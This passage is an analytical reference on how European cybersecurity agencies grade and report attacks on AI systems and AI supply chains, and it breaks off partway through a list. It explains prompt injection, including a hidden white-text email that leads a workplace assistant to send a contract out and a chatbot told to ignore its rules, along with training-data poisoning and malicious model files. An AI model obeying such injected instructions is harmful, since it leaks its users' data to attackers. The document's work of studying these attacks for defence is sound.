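# How European threat reports judge attacks on AI systems and AI supply chains

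## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and who reports on it in Europe

The European Union and several European governments run cybersecurity agencies that publish threat reports, which describe what attackers did over a given period and what the agencies expect them to do next. These reports mostly cover artificial intelligence as something attackers use. A smaller part concerns attacks on AI itself, where the target is a model, an application built on a model, or a component used to build either. Such an attack might be an email that makes an AI office assistant leak files, or a downloadable model that infects the computer of whoever opens it. Some of these attacks have happened to real organisations and others nobody has seen outside a laboratory, and the agencies' wording does not always make clear which are which.

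*Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, a short note by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, defines an AI system as a set of hardware and software in which at least one component runs a model obtained by statistical learning, that is, by applying a learning algorithm to training data. Securing it, like securing any computer system, means keeping data confidential and the system intact and available in the face of an attacker. An error with no attacker behind it, such as a chatbot making up a court ruling, is therefore not an attack. ANSSI leaves such errors to the separate field of safety unless they give an attacker a way in. In one of its examples, a coding assistant writes insecure code by mistake, a company puts the code into its products, and an attacker later exploits the hole.

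### Tool, lure and target

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the yearly report of the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes AI in three roles found in threat reports, as a tool, a lure and a target. AI is a tool when a criminal uses a language model to draft a phishing email; the victim is the person who receives it. AI is a lure when criminals set up a website that imitates a popular product, such as the video generator Kling AI, and visitors who think they are installing the product install malware. This fraud need not involve an AI system. AI is a target when the attacker goes after the model, the application or the components. This report covers only AI as a target.

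Jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model drops its restrictions, is in a sense an attack on the model. But when a criminal jailbreaks ChatGPT to write malware, the harm falls on whoever receives the malware, so ANSSI's *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a summary of the threat in 2025, covers jailbreaking in its chapter on attackers' use of AI. Its chapter on AI systems as targets includes criminals who stole ChatGPT passwords with malware on users' computers, and Samsung employees who gave ChatGPT confidential information about semiconductors. The Samsung leak had no attacker, so it was not an attack by ANSSI's own definition. The stolen passwords are harder to classify. They count here as ordinary credential theft, unless the account gives access to the building or shipping of AI software.

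The agencies also blur the roles in places where they write quickly. In their executive summary, Boutemeur and colleagues list model poisoning alongside jailbroken models and synthetic media as things that make attackers more effective. Poisoning a model is an attack on it, but a reader who takes the list at face value will mistake it for a tool.

### Training, integration and querying

ANSSI says systems built on large language models could be open to new kinds of attack when developers train the model, when an organisation integrates it into its own systems, and when people query it.

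Training-data poisoning means planting corrupt or false data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might publish a large number of web pages that praise an unsafe software library and wait for an AI developer to collect them along with the rest of the web. The finished model would then recommend the library to programmers, without the attacker ever touching the developer's computers. ANSSI treats training as part of the supply chain of a system already in use, since compromised data mean a compromised model and therefore a compromised system. False AI-generated text that piles up on the internet may also spoil training data, and ANSSI mentions this as a problem that needs no attack campaign. Such text counts as poisoning only if somebody planted it for that purpose.

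Integration is the step at which an organisation connects a finished model to its own software. The danger ANSSI names at this step is a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. For example, a programmer might download a code-writing model from a public model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set by training, but some common file formats can also carry code that runs when software opens the file. A malicious model file is one that runs an attacker's code in this way. ANSSI describes the backdoor as arriving on the user's computer when the user downloads the model. The code runs only when something loads the file, but many tools download and load a model in one step.

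Querying is the everyday use of the model, and the typical attack on it is prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one continuous text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other content. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model's input, for example, telling a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and list other people's orders. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in content that the model will read later.

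The indirect form matters most for workplace assistants, language-model products connected to an organisation's mail, files or other internal systems. For example, an attacker sends an employee an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to find the latest contract and send it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden line and, if nothing in the product stops it, sends the contract out without the employee having clicked on anything. *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises ENISA's 2026 edition as saying that AI applications interest attackers because they may have access to sensitive files, credentials and browser sessions, so breaking into one can open a route to the systems behind it.

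ANSSI's scheme follows the life of the model, and some attacks don't fit it neatly. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from Britain's NCSC, lists supply-chain attacks and ordinary vulnerabilities in the surrounding software alongside direct and indirect prompt injection. A supply-chain attack can also target the AI development pipeline, meaning the libraries, build systems, coding assistants and accounts that people use to make and ship AI software. For example, an attacker can take over a library maintainer's account and add malicious code without touching a model.

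Prompt injection can reach the development pipeline through coding assistants. Boutemeur and colleagues mention the Rules File Backdoor, a form of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker puts instructions into the configuration files that assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read. Language models also sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker publishes a malicious package under one of these invented names and waits for a programmer to install it, without injecting anything into the assistant. In ANSSI's terms, the invented name is a safety fault until somebody registers it.

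### Two things called a poisoned model

The word "poisoned" is confusing because writers use it for two very different attacks. Boutemeur and colleagues use it for models on hosting sites that attackers reportedly used to distribute trojanised packages (software with malware hidden inside), where the harmful code is in a file. ANSSI uses the French word for poisoning, *empoisonnement*, as the heading of a section on the manipulation of training data, which changes a model's weights so that it behaves harmfully. ANSSI covers models that run code on the user's computer in a different section, on the compromise of software and the theft of data.

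Harmful code in a model file attacks the computer when it loads the file, much like any infected download. The model may still work normally, and a scanner can look for the code without querying the model. Harmful behaviour in the weights affects the people who rely on the model's answers rather than the computer, perhaps only when a certain phrase comes up. A scanner cannot find it by looking for suspicious code, because the weights are only numbers. Evidence of one kind of attack is therefore not evidence of the other. A security company that finds a hundred infected files on a public hub does not know from this whether anybody has corrupted a model's training.

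"Backdoor" has the same two meanings. In ANSSI's list of the three points of attack, the backdoor is in the model, but later on the same page it is something a malicious model installs on a workstation. Below, "malicious model file" always means the code, and "training-data poisoning" always means the corrupted training.

### Threat reports, guidance and the agencies behind them

A threat report describes what attackers did or are likely to do, while guidance tells organisations how to protect themselves. ANSSI issues both. Its 2026 summary describes the threat, and the foreword refers readers to a separate guide with security recommendations for generative AI systems. Guidance can usefully cover attacks that nobody has yet carried out, so the inclusion of an attack in guidance is not evidence that it has happened. The two categories overlap somewhat, since ENISA and CERT-EU both close their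 threat reports with recommendations.

Five agencies matter most here, and they differ in whom they serve and in what they can see.

- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, serves the Union and its member states, and it collects incidents mainly from open sources, with some anonymised information from member states and from members of its partnership programme.
- CERT-EU is the cybersecurity service of the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, whose systems it monitors and whose serious incidents it helps to handle.
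- ANSSI serves the French state and the country's most important operators, and sees what victims report to it and what its own investigators find.
- Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, protects the federal government's networks and receives incident reports from operators of critical infrastructure.
- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC, serves government, companies and the public in a country outside the EU, and draws on classified intelligence as well as on industry, academic and open sources.

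These positions affect how far a reader can rely on each organisation. ENISA does not intervene in incidents or run its own investigations, according to HeadTopics' *Enisa 2026*, an Italian news summary, so its knowledge of any particular attack is usually second-hand. But it footnotes much of what it relays, so a reader can check the original source. The NCSC's analysts may know of unpublished cases, but a reader cannot check a judgement that rests on classified material. CERT-EU directly monitors a small and unusual group of organisations, and its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this gives CERT-EU a better view of them than it gets of everyone else from outside disclosures.

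### Four grades of realisation

To compare such different kinds of evidence, this reference sorts threats into four grades that it defines itself. No agency uses these grades, and an agency might well dispute the grade given to a particular threat.

| Grade | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Somebody has explained how the attack might work, but nobody has shown it working |
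| Demonstrated | Researchers have built a proof of concept, a working demonstration without a malicious user |
| Exploited somewhere | Malicious actors have used the attack outside the laboratory, according to a credible account |
| Confirmed in an agency's own cases | One of the agencies has met the attack in an incident that it handled or investigated itself |

In a hypothetical case, a recruitment firm in Canada gives its AI assistant access to applicants' files. An applicant hides a line of text in a CV that makes the assistant email forty other people's files to an outside address. The security company that cleans up afterwards publishes an account, which a European agency cites in its annual report. This attack is an indirect prompt injection, and its grade is "exploited somewhere". The citation does not raise the grade, because the agency only read about the case. The attack would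 have received the top grade if the agency's own staff had investigated it at a ministry. If the security company had only tried it on a test mailbox, even an alarming account would not have raised the grade above "demonstrated".

The grades measure evidence, not danger or frequency. A single confirmed case can be trivial, and an attack with a low grade may be happening undetected. Boutemeur and colleagues note that espionage campaigns typically become public between six months and more than four years after they happen, so a grade can only describe what people knew on a given date. Malicious files on a public hub are hard to grade because they are evidence of an attacker's activity but not necessarily of harm to anyone.

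### How the agencies mark uncertainty

Intelligence analysts found long ago that readers interpret words like "probably" very differently. Many agencies therefore use words of estimative probability, which are fixed phrases tied to ranges of probability. The NCSC uses the yardstick common to British government intelligence assessment, on which a "realistic possibility" is a chance a little below one half and "almost certain" means about 95 per cent or more. A casual reader might not guess that "realistic possibility" means a lower probability than "likely".

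ENISA also uses the phrases to separate its own assessments from what it has taken from others. ENISA (2026) is giving its own judgement when it writes that several dynamics of 2025 are "likely to persist", but Boutemeur and colleagues are passing on someone else's finding when they write that attackers "reportedly" used poisoned models.

The NCSC considers that the spread of AI through British technology "almost certainly" gives adversaries more to attack. This is a confident estimate of exposure, not evidence that anyone has broken in. An estimate of this kind does not change a threat's grade, however strongly it is worded.

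French writers use the conditional for claims they pass on without vouching for them. ANSSI writes that the operators of Charcoal Typhoon, a hacking operation with reputed links to China, *auraient utilisé* generative AI to produce phishing content. The phrase literally means "would have used", but the natural English is "reportedly used". When ANSSI reports from its own investigations, it drops the conditional and writes that it *a pu observer* ("was able to observe") websites that appeared to be AI-generated.

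But ANSSI also uses the conditional for possibility, as when it writes that language-model systems *pourraient* ("could") be vulnerable to new attacks. It even uses the conditional for a published experiment on poisoning, so the form signals distance from a source more than doubt about the result. The indicative does not prove that ANSSI saw something for itself either. ANSSI states in the indicative that attackers use slopsquatting, but its footnote cites an outside publication.

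## ENISA's incident collections: what the counts show about attacks on AI

ENISA bases its yearly Threat Landscape on a collection of thousands of incidents, but Boutemeur and colleagues do not say in the 2025 edition how many were attacks on AI systems. Press accounts of the 2026 edition do not mention a number either. The 2025 edition discusses AI as a target mostly in a single paragraph, whose footnotes cite mainly security companies.

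### How ENISA makes the collection

ENISA's open sources include security companies' blog posts, newspaper stories and ransomware gangs' announcements of their attacks. Its analysts curate this material, partly to avoid overstating the threat. For example, when an incident affects an organisation that works in several sectors, they either choose one sector or record it as unknown. In the 2025 edition, 28.5% of incidents have no sector, because the original source did not mention one or described the victim only in terms such as "private company".

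Which incidents appear in a collection like this depends heavily on who wants publicity. Hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, announce their attacks on Telegram because they want attention. Their usual method is DDoS, flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding. DDoS makes up 76.7% of the incidents in the 2025 edition, though a later chapter gives 81.4% and does not explain the difference. Ransomware gangs post their victims' names on leak sites to press them to pay. Claims on leak sites and criminal forums account for 81% of the cybercrime activity that ENISA recorded. A company that has lost files through its AI assistant has no comparable reason to tell the public.

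Boutemeur and colleagues acknowledge that open sources and voluntary contributions do not give a complete picture, and that vague reports, which may give an incident's location only as "Europe", affect the data. They also warn that more reporting of a threat does not necessarily mean more attacks, because it may only reflect the audience's interests. A flaw in a famous chatbot attracts far more attention than the same flaw in accounting software, so the number of articles about attacks on AI could rise steeply while the number of attacks stayed flat.

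### Two editions that overlap

The Threat Landscape normally covers July to June, according to ENISA's web page *Cyber Threats*. The 2025 edition followed this pattern, but the 2026 edition covers the calendar year 2025, so both include the first half of 2025. Most of the figures for the 2026 edition come from Help Net Security, and those on attackers' motives come from *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*, a Romanian news report by cursdeguvernare.ro. The numbers in brackets below are incident counts calculated from the percentages.

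| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| DDoS | 76.7% (about 3,740) | 51.3% (about 4,240) |
| Break-ins | 17.8%, called "intrusions" (about 870) | 39.5%, called "unauthorised access" (about 3,260) |
| Ideological motive | almost 80% | 57.3% |
| Espionage | 7.2% (about 350) | 6.3% (about 520) |

The 2026 edition contains 69% more incidents than the one before, but that figure is not a reliable measure of how much attacks grew. In the row on break-ins, the older edition has about 870 over twelve months, so at most 870 can belong to the six months that the editions share. If the two editions' labels meant the same thing and nothing else had changed, the second half of 2025 would have to contain at least 2,390 break-ins, nearly three times as many as the previous twelve months. Late reports about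 the first half of 2025 might explain part of this, but it seems more likely that ENISA changed what it collects or what it counts as a break-in.

Even if both editions had counted attacks on AI, the difference between the counts would be weak evidence about whether such attacks were becoming more common.

### Where ENISA would file an attack on AI

Boutemeur and colleagues sort their incidents by type, motive, sector and entry method, among other things, but their discussion of these categories never mentions AI as a kind of victim. The entry methods are phishing (about 60%), exploitation of vulnerabilities (21.3%), botnets (9.9%), malicious applications (8%) and insiders (0.8%). These add up to 100%, so prompt injection is not counted separately. An analyst would presumably put an attacker's email that hijacked a workplace assistant under phishing, and would probably put a malicious model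 file under malicious applications.

The edition also breaks threats down by category: 42.4% mobile, 27.3% web, 18.2% operational technology (the computers that run machinery) and 10.6% supply chain. ENISA does not identify the remaining 1.5%, which could in principle be AI. It also does not give the total behind these percentages, which cannot be all 4,875 incidents because more than three quarters of those were DDoS attacks and had nothing to do with phones. The percentages match 28, 18, 12 and 7 items out of 66. If the total was 66, one item would be left over, so an AI category in the remainder would have a single entry.

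The figures on vulnerabilities also show little about attacks on AI. ENISA found reports of at least 115 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited against organisations in the EU. Boutemeur and colleagues name the products that dominate this set. They are mail servers, remote-access equipment and other office and developer software, such as Microsoft Exchange, Citrix NetScaler and Confluence, and none is an AI product. This is weak evidence that attackers in the period mostly broke in through older kinds of software, since a list of the most common products would leave out an AI tool that attackers had exploited only a few times.

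For the 2026 edition, Help Net Security lists the key threats as cybercrime, state-linked activity, foreign information manipulation, hacktivism and vulnerability exploitation. It reports that DDoS and unauthorised access make up 90.8% of the incidents but does not identify the other 9.2%. An older edition, which ENISA summarises on its website, had seven "prime" threats, which included supply-chain attacks but not attacks on AI.

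ENISA does have categories for AI systems as targets, but they are in a separate report, its December 2020 threat landscape for artificial intelligence. That report covered the stages of an AI system's life, listed the parts an attacker could target and classified the threats to them. It described what could go wrong but did not count attacks. Boutemeur and colleagues do not use its categories to sort their incidents.

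### The paragraph on AI as a target

The 2025 edition covers AI in section 4.5, "Predictable use of AI", one of five general trends. Boutemeur and colleagues give the three roles of AI very unequal space, as the footnotes roughly show. Of the section's 34 footnotes, 21 support passages on AI as a tool, seven the passage on AI as a lure and six the paragraph on AI as a target. Five of those six cite security companies and one cites a research preprint. None cites a victim or a national authority, and the paragraph does not name any European organisation whose AI was attacked.

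The paragraph starts with ENISA's statement that it "observed" the targeting of the AI supply chain, followed by two examples. The first, sourced to the company ReversingLabs, is infected models on hosting sites and infected packages on PyPI, a public site for Python libraries. ENISA says attackers reportedly used these to distribute malware. The second, sourced to Pillar Security, is the Rules File Backdoor, a technique that hides instructions in coding assistants' configuration files. ENISA describes only what this technique makes possible, but a reader who skims the sentence may think attackers had used it too.

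ENISA next mentions slopsquatting, citing the company Socket in a footnote. It says only that someone had introduced the term, which is a much weaker claim than ANSSI's statement, mentioned above, that attackers use the technique.

ENISA also mentions a critical vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI workplace assistant. The only footnote cites Aim Security on Copilot, so the Langflow vulnerability has no source. ENISA describes both vulnerabilities as "discovered", which leaves open whether anyone other than researchers exploited them.

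The last example is the most doubtful. ENISA writes that the infrastructure behind AI systems is also vulnerable and cites CVE-2024-27564, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. ENISA identifies the flaw by a commit, a specific version in a code repository, and says that OpenAI's ChatGPT uses this code. Identifying a ChatGPT flaw this way is odd because OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's code. The source is a post by the company Veriti whose URL includes the words "actively exploited", but ENISA itself writes only that the infrastructure was vulnerable. It would be unwise to cite this case as an attack on OpenAI without independent confirmation.

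In section 4.2, on attacks through suppliers, Boutemeur and colleagues describe one further case, a campaign in late 2024 in which attackers compromised several companies' Chrome extensions, especially those related to AI and to virtual private networks (VPNs). The footnotes cite the companies Cyberhaven, Darktrace, Malwarebytes and Sekoia. An extension that connects the browser to a language model is an application built on a model, so the AI extensions were targets by the definition used here. The case is borderline, though, because the attackers treated VPN extensions the same way and nothing in ENISA's description suggests that they interfered with a model.

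The grades in the following table are based only on ENISA's description of each case. Checking the original accounts could change them.

| Case | ENISA's source | What ENISA claims | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected models and Python packages | ReversingLabs | Attackers reportedly used them to spread malware | Exploited somewhere, with no victim named |
| Rules File Backdoor | Pillar Security | The technique enables an attacker to inject instructions | Demonstrated |
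| Slopsquatting | Socket | The term now exists | Hypothetical |
| Subverting what a model is meant to do | A research preprint | Researchers identified several proofs of concept | Demonstrated |
| Flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Security | Somebody discovered it | Demonstrated |
| Flaw in Langflow | None | Somebody discovered it | Demonstrated |
| CVE-2024-27564 | Veriti | AI infrastructure was vulnerable | Demonstrated, or exploited somewhere if Veriti is right |
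| AI browser extensions | Cyberhaven, Darktrace, Malwarebytes, Sekoia | Attackers compromised several companies' extensions | Exploited somewhere |

The grade "demonstrated" for the Copilot and Langflow flaws and CVE-2024-27564 is based on the assumption that whoever found each flaw also showed that it could be exploited. No case gets the top grade, which is unsurprising because ENISA does not investigate incidents itself. The two cases that clearly involve real attackers are the infected packages and models, and the browser extensions. Both are software supply chain attacks of a kind that existed long before language models. ENISA describes no case of an attacker using prompt injection against somebody's assistant.

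### Is misuse really more common than attack?

In the same paragraph, Boutemeur and colleagues write that public evidence "suggests" that people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems directly. This is the closest the edition comes to measuring AI as a target, though it compares two frequencies without giving a figure for either. The comparison matters because ENISA might have been tempted to make the newer threat sound bigger.

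The sentence has one footnote, which cites the research preprint in the table. It is unclear whether the footnote is meant to support the comparison or only the proofs of concept in the second half of the sentence. Either way, researchers posted the preprint in June 2024, before the edition's twelve-month reporting period began on 1 July, so it can't be evidence of what attackers did during that period.

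Misuse of AI systems would appear more often in public evidence than attacks on them even if the two were equally common, because misuse is easier to observe. When a hacking group uses ChatGPT or Gemini, OpenAI or Google can see the conversations, and ENISA cites reports that both companies have published about such groups. But if someone plants an instruction in an email to a company's AI assistant, that company's staff are best placed to notice, and they may not know what to look for. None of the sources in ENISA's paragraph can observe assistants across Europe as well as OpenAI can observe its own users.

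The comparison is probably still right. A criminal can have a chatbot write a phishing email in a minute. Hijacking a workplace AI assistant takes more effort, since the attacker has to find an organisation that uses one and work out what the assistant can access. But the comparison is a plausible judgement by ENISA rather than a finding from the 4,875 incidents.

### Stronger claims in the summary and the press release

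The executive summary of the 2025 edition gives a different impression, because it lists "model poisoning techniques" among adversaries' methods. Section 4.5 has no case of an attacker corrupting a model's training. The phrase most likely refers to the infected models on hosting sites, which Boutemeur and colleagues also call "poisoned". The edition has some evidence of these, but it comes from one security company and is qualified by a "reportedly" that the summary omits for this item. If the phrase refers to corrupted training, the edition contains no evidence for it except, perhaps, some of the researchers' proofs of concept.

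The press release, ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, calls AI "a new point of exposure" and states that attacks on the AI supply chain are "on the rise". Showing a rise requires counts from at least two dates, and Section 4.5 gives none. The 10.6% figure for supply-chain threats covers supply chains of every kind and is given without a comparable figure from an earlier year. Boutemeur and colleagues report a "surge" in malicious browser extensions in late 2024, but they do not say how large it was or how many of the extensions were related to AI.

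ENISA's best-known number about AI also became broader in the summary. Section 4.5 cites a security company's report that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. The executive summary and the press release say that AI-supported phishing made up more than 80% of observed social engineering "worldwide", and social engineering also includes phone calls and fake job offers. The figure concerns AI as a tool rather than a target, but the change suggests that ENISA compressed the AI passages without much care, and "on the rise" may have a similar origin. Attacks on the AI supply chain may well have increased, but the data in the 2025 edition are not evidence either way.

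### AI applications in the 2026 edition

In the 2025 edition, ENISA called the use of AI in companies a "potentially vulnerable new attack surface" and illustrated this with flaws in particular products. The 2026 edition seems to put more weight on what AI applications can access, which makes them attractive to attackers. Help Net Security reports that this includes development environments as well as the files and credentials mentioned above, and that AI-linked development tools give attackers further opportunities against organisations and their customers.

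This better explains why attackers would target AI applications, but the claim that these applications "have become" targets needs at least one case to support it, and Help Net Security names none. Its only detailed example of an attack through a supplier is a ransomware attack on a Swedish IT company, which affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities and did not involve AI.

cursdeguvernare.ro relays ENISA's view that malicious groups increasingly use AI both as a tool and as a target for exploitation, which is close to the wording of the 2025 edition with "increasingly" added. Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* reports from the conclusions that cybercriminals, state-linked groups and propagandists made AI part of their methods during 2025, often in a supporting role. This concerns AI as a tool, and ENISA's caution about it is noteworthy, because it is the use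 of AI for which the agency has by far the most material. Neither account includes an attack on an AI system.

ENISA also publishes a broader assessment every two years, the State of Cybersecurity in the Union. The latest covers 2025 and 2026. According to TechCentral.ie's *European cyber security watchdog* and UA.News' *ENISA assesses cyber threat level for the EU as substantial*, its material on AI covers convincing phishing messages, deepfakes, faster discovery of vulnerabilities, malware development and fraudulent websites that exploit the popularity of generative AI. In all of these, attackers use AI as a tool or a lure. The assessment also calls for reducing supply chain risk, which could include risk from AI components, but neither account makes that connection.

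### How a break-in through an AI system could disappear

ENISA's incident counts can miss an attack on an AI system when only its later effects become public. Suppose an attacker emails hidden instructions to an engineering firm in Bavaria, and the firm's AI assistant reads them and passes on a password from an old message. A few days later the attacker logs in with the password, copies the firm's drawings and encrypts its servers. The attacker then names the firm on a leak site, and ENISA's analysts record a ransomware incident at a German manufacturer. They don't record the attack on the assistant, because nobody outside the firm, and quite possibly nobody inside it, knows that it happened.

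The figures that Help Net Security reports from the 2026 edition show how often a record of this kind lacks the crucial detail:

- Unauthorised access made up 39.5% of 8,257 incidents, or about 3,260.
- ENISA identified how the attacker got in for 5.2% of these, or about 170.
- Exploitation of a vulnerability accounted for 60.4% of the 170, or about 100.

ENISA does not know the entry method in about 3,090 of the 3,260 cases. As Help Net Security points out, the 60.4% for vulnerability exploitation is a share of only the cases where the method is known. The figures do not establish that exploitation has nearly tripled from the 21.3% in the 2025 edition, because the new figure covers a small fraction of break-ins and the 2025 edition does not say how many of its cases had a known entry method.

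If one break-in in a hundred had begun with an AI system (an invented rate that keeps the arithmetic easy), the collection would contain about 33 such cases. If ENISA learned the entry method in 5.2% of them, as it did overall, it would identify fewer than two on average, with roughly a one-in-six chance of identifying none (0.948^33 ≈ 0.17).

Even if ENISA had checked all 170 known cases and found no AI system among the entry points, there could still have been dozens of break-ins through AI systems. Under a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, if something occurs in none of *n* randomly chosen cases, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here 3/170 is about 1.8%, and 1.8% of 3,260 is about 58. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 170 are not a random sample. An exploited flaw in a mail server often leaves traces that investigators know how to find,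 and national agencies publish warnings about it. A sentence in an email that misled an AI assistant may leave no trace if the firm does not keep records of what the assistant read and did.

Even when an attacker is known to have entered through AI, ENISA's counts might not show it. If the firm in Bavaria published a full account, an analyst could reasonably record the entry method as phishing, since the attack arrived by email. An attack on an exposed Langflow server would count as exploitation of a vulnerability, and a malicious model file as a supply-chain compromise. These labels are correct, but they don't show whether the victim was an AI system, and ENISA's published breakdowns have no category for that.

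None of this is evidence that such break-ins are common. The same gap would also hide break-ins through office printers, and attackers who can still get in with an ordinary phishing email have little need for more inventive methods. ENISA's counts are consistent with either no attacks on AI systems in Europe or a fair number of them. Someone would have to examine the victims' computers and logs to find out which is true, as some of the other agencies do.

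## What agencies know from their own cases

ANSSI investigates break-ins itself, so its statements about what it has or has not seen are based partly on its own cases. In its February 2026 summary, ANSSI says it was not yet aware of any incident in which an attacker had manipulated the training data of a generative AI model.

The statement covers only training-data poisoning. Because the summary deals only with generative AI, the statement also excludes, for example, a poisoned model that recognises people on camera. ANSSI makes no comparable statement about prompt injection or malicious model files, and it neither claims nor denies having had cases of its own.

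The statement also depends on what counts as an incident. ANSSI's *Cyber Threat Overview 2025*, its yearly report on observed threats, defines an incident as an event in which ANSSI can confirm that a malicious actor successfully attacked the victim's information system. Poisoning through planted web pages does not involve entering the developer's systems, so it is unclear whether ANSSI would count it.

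The February 2026 summary contains a similar denial about AI as a tool, with ANSSI writing that it knows of no cyberattacks against French targets carried out with the help of AI. Yet the same page describes the apparently AI-generated websites mentioned earlier, which hosted malware or collected technical data about visitors. Perhaps the visitors were not French, or perhaps ANSSI does not count building a website as carrying out an attack. Either way, the denial depends on criteria that ANSSI does not explain.

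### The sources behind ANSSI's other claims

The rest of ANSSI's chapter on AI as a target contains almost nothing from the agency's own casework. Two of the 16 works it cites come from the French state. One is ANSSI's security guide, and the other is a report on information manipulation by VIGINUM, the service that monitors foreign interference online. The other 14 come from four companies, two foreign public bodies and eight newspapers, broadcasters and other publications, including an accountancy journal that ANSSI cites for its basic list of points where someone could attack a language model.

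The claim that a downloaded model can install a backdoor on the user's computer comes from the security company JFrog. The claim about slopsquatting comes from Socket, which ENISA also cites. ANSSI also warns about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data. It says attackers "can" exploit flaws in the software that makes these connections, which may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. Its source is an Elastic Security Labs guide to possible attacks and defences, and ANSSI names no victim.

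Even the phrase *a pu observer* ("was able to observe"), which ANSSI uses elsewhere for its own investigations, does not reliably show that a claim comes from its own cases. In the section on poisoning, ANSSI uses it for AI models with built-in restrictions or censorship, but the footnotes cite *The Guardian* on DeepSeek and *Le Monde* on Grok. ANSSI acknowledges that this subject is outside its remit. A developer who censors their own model is not attacking it, so the observation adds nothing to the evidence on poisoning.

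This does not make the chapter unreliable. ANSSI may have good reasons to trust JFrog or Socket and may know of cases it cannot publish. But someone who cites the chapter as evidence that France's cybersecurity agency has seen malicious models is relying on a company's blog post.

### Stolen chatbot accounts and the Samsung leak

Only two passages in the chapter describe events with identifiable victims, and both are ordinary security problems. In the first, criminals compromised more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts between 2022 and 2023 and sold them on forums. ANSSI's source is a 22 June 2023 article in the newspaper *Les Echos*.

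The criminals used infostealers, malicious programs that search a computer for saved passwords, session cookies (small files that keep a user logged in to a website) and similar data. An infostealer does not have to be designed to target AI services. It copies whatever the browser has saved, which may include a ChatGPT password along with passwords for a bank and a streaming service. The thieves did not need to break into OpenAI's systems or interfere with the model.

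The accounts are still worth stealing because chatbots keep a history of conversations. For example, a lawyer might use ChatGPT on a home computer to shorten a client's contract. If her son then installs a game on that computer that is infected with password-stealing malware, whoever buys her password can log in and read the contract. ANSSI is concerned about this kind of exposure, where employees use AI accounts for work and someone else gains access to them.

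ANSSI regularly encounters infostealers in cases of data theft. In February 2025, several French food and farming companies found an infostealer disguised as the Chromium browser on their computers. ANSSI also names Rhadamanthys as one of the programs used to steal ChatGPT accounts. An international police operation dismantled Rhadamanthys's infrastructure in November 2025, and ANSSI helped the French police identify and notify victims of the programs it targeted. ANSSI does not say whether any of the victims in these cases lost a chatbot account.

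The second event is the Samsung leak, which had no attacker. ANSSI dates it to June 2023, but cites an article by the broadcaster RFI from 9 April 2023, so the leak must have happened earlier. ANSSI may have mistakenly used the date of the article on the ChatGPT accounts, the source listed just before RFI's.

### Why ANSSI expects ordinary attacks

A year before the summary, ANSSI had given a reason to expect cases like the stolen accounts. It judged in *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release after the AI summit in Paris, that classic attack scenarios remained the most credible ones against AI systems. An AI system is still software, with user accounts that attackers can hijack and components that may have vulnerabilities. An attacker can often shut down a company's AI with a stolen administrator password.

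ANSSI described three further kinds of attack that are specific to AI. Each comes with an invented example:

- Poisoning: an attacker tampers with the model behind a warehouse's video surveillance, so that it treats anyone wearing a certain colour as harmless and does not raise the alarm.
- Extraction: an industrial spy recovers a vaccine formula from a pharmaceutical company's AI system.
- Evasion: a fraudster changes the details of a bank transfer so that the bank's model does not classify it as fraud, without altering the model itself.

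ANSSI considered these attacks less credible in the near future than classic ones. It added that the hypothetical warehouse attack would be particularly complex and would need a great deal of planning.

ANSSI's risk analysis drew on consultations with public and private organisations that had experience with AI, and ANSSI did not present the judgement as the result of counting incidents. ANSSI and its partners also held a crisis exercise with nearly 250 participants, whose scenario included an attack on an AI system and its supply chain, but this was training rather than a real case. The judgement is also old for this field, and ANSSI did not repeat it in the 2026 summary, where it says only that the kinds of attackers likely to target AI systems seem similar to those that attack conventional ones.

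If the judgement is right, an agency can miss attacks on AI systems in its own cases as easily as ENISA can in its counts, because the most likely ones look like any other attack.

ANSSI's yearly overview reports that the agency dealt with 3,586 security events in 2025, of which 1,366 met its definition of an incident, almost the same number as in 2024 (1,361). They include 128 ransomware attacks and 196 incidents involving data theft, and these two groups overlap. Yet the overview's passage on AI as a target describes no incident, only what might happen. Attackers "may" try to alter training data, and compromising an AI system that writes code "could" be a new kind of supply-chain attack.

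The 1,366 incidents are not representative of France as a whole. About three quarters come from education and research, government, healthcare and telecommunications, partly because public bodies are more inclined to report to ANSSI. The overview also concentrates on the most serious incidents, so a leak of a few emails by a small company's AI assistant would probably not appear in it, even if the company reported the leak.

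### CERT-EU's nine significant incidents

CERT-EU's report on 2025 allows a closer check, because it accounts for every significant incident that the service handled at the EU's institutions. There were nine. CERT-EU gives the way in for eight of them:

- Two began with zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists.
- Two involved vulnerabilities in industrial control systems.
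- Two exploited stack-based buffer overflows, an old type of programming error that lets an attacker overwrite part of a program's memory.
- One involved the compromise of a firewall.
- One came through a service provider that had access to an institution's internal systems.

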